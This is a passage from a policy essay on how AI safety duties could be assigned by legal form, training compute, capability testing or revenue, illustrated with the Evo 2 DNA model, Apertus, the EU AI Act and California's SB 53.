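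The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, released Evo 2, a model of DNA with up to 40 billion weights, in February 2025. The developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. They left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants because they worried about misuse. But they published the weights, so someone with the skill and data could train the model further on those viruses.

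Later that year, researchers at Arc and Stanford used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. These viruses may help treat infections that antibiotics cannot cure. The experiment is also a reason to assess the risks of such models regardless of who builds them.

Non-profits have some advantages. They have no shareholders pressing them to release a product before a rival does, and a university model may reach far fewer people than a popular chatbot. But universities value publication, and nobody can recall published weights. A small laboratory may also have no specialist team to test for dangerous abilities or protect unreleased weights from theft. It makes sense to give such a laboratory free advice and testing, but its lack of money is a weak reason to exempt a hazardous model from checks.

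### Compute, capability and revenue thresholds

Legislators can assign safety duties based on how much computation was used in training, what the model can do, or how much the developer earns.

| Test | When a regulator can apply it | Difficulty of checking | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Before training | Low | Hazardous models from exempt bodies, later changes of form |
| Compute | Before or during training | Moderate | Small specialised models, more efficient methods |
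| Capability | Mostly after training | High | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal |
| Revenue | Before training | Low | Well-funded developers with few sales |

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The threshold in California's SB 53 is 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million on the assumptions used above. Apertus 1.5 took about 7 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds.

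A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and the total does not depend on the developer's tax status or motives. But a compute threshold may miss a dangerous model. By the same rule of thumb, training Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the European threshold, yet a biology model may be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements. A threshold also becomes out of date as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation.

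Capability tests come closest to measuring the hazard itself. A regulator can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen or can break into a company's network unaided. But testing takes experts and time, and a model may do poorly only because the testers prompted it badly. Testing also happens after the developer has the model, when somebody could already have stolen it.

California sets its thresholds by both compute and revenue. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Revenue is easy to check and a reasonable guide to who can afford an audit, and the threshold spares small firms that could not afford the paperwork. But it would also spare a start-up that had raised $2 billion from investors and sold nothing from those duties, so revenue is a poor way to decide which models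 need an audit.

A sensible law could use compute to identify which developers must report, then require tests of their models' capabilities and impose further requirements where the results are worrying. It would need a separate way to cover small models in dangerous fields such as virology. Legal form could still affect who pays for the tests.

### The case for using form

Legal form is a much better basis for granting access to data than for judging danger. A publisher or regulator can confirm in minutes that a university is accredited, without inspecting its code or guessing its intentions. Unusual associations take longer to check, as the LAION case shows, but most applicants are ordinary universities, hospitals and libraries. They also benefit from knowing whether they qualify before they start copying.

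An exemption also supports research that companies have less reason to do. Few firms would publish everything about a model so that others could study it. AI Singapore chose Apertus partly because its researchers needed to know exactly what data the model was trained on. Even if public models remain two years behind, outsiders can use them to study how training data affects behaviour, which they cannot do when a model's maker keeps the data secret.

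The other advantage is trust, especially for health records. Patients can more easily understand a promise that only public hospitals and universities will use their records than a promise about "scientific research", a term that European law has yet to define consistently. The clearer promise might persuade more people to share their data. It would have to cover trained models too, or patients could later learn that a company had acquired a model the university trained on their records.

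None of this gives universities the means to train stronger models. Researchers in the EU already have a right to mine text and data that rightsholders cannot opt out of, and Apertus still uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources. A government that wants more capable public models should therefore start by paying for computers and the people who run them.
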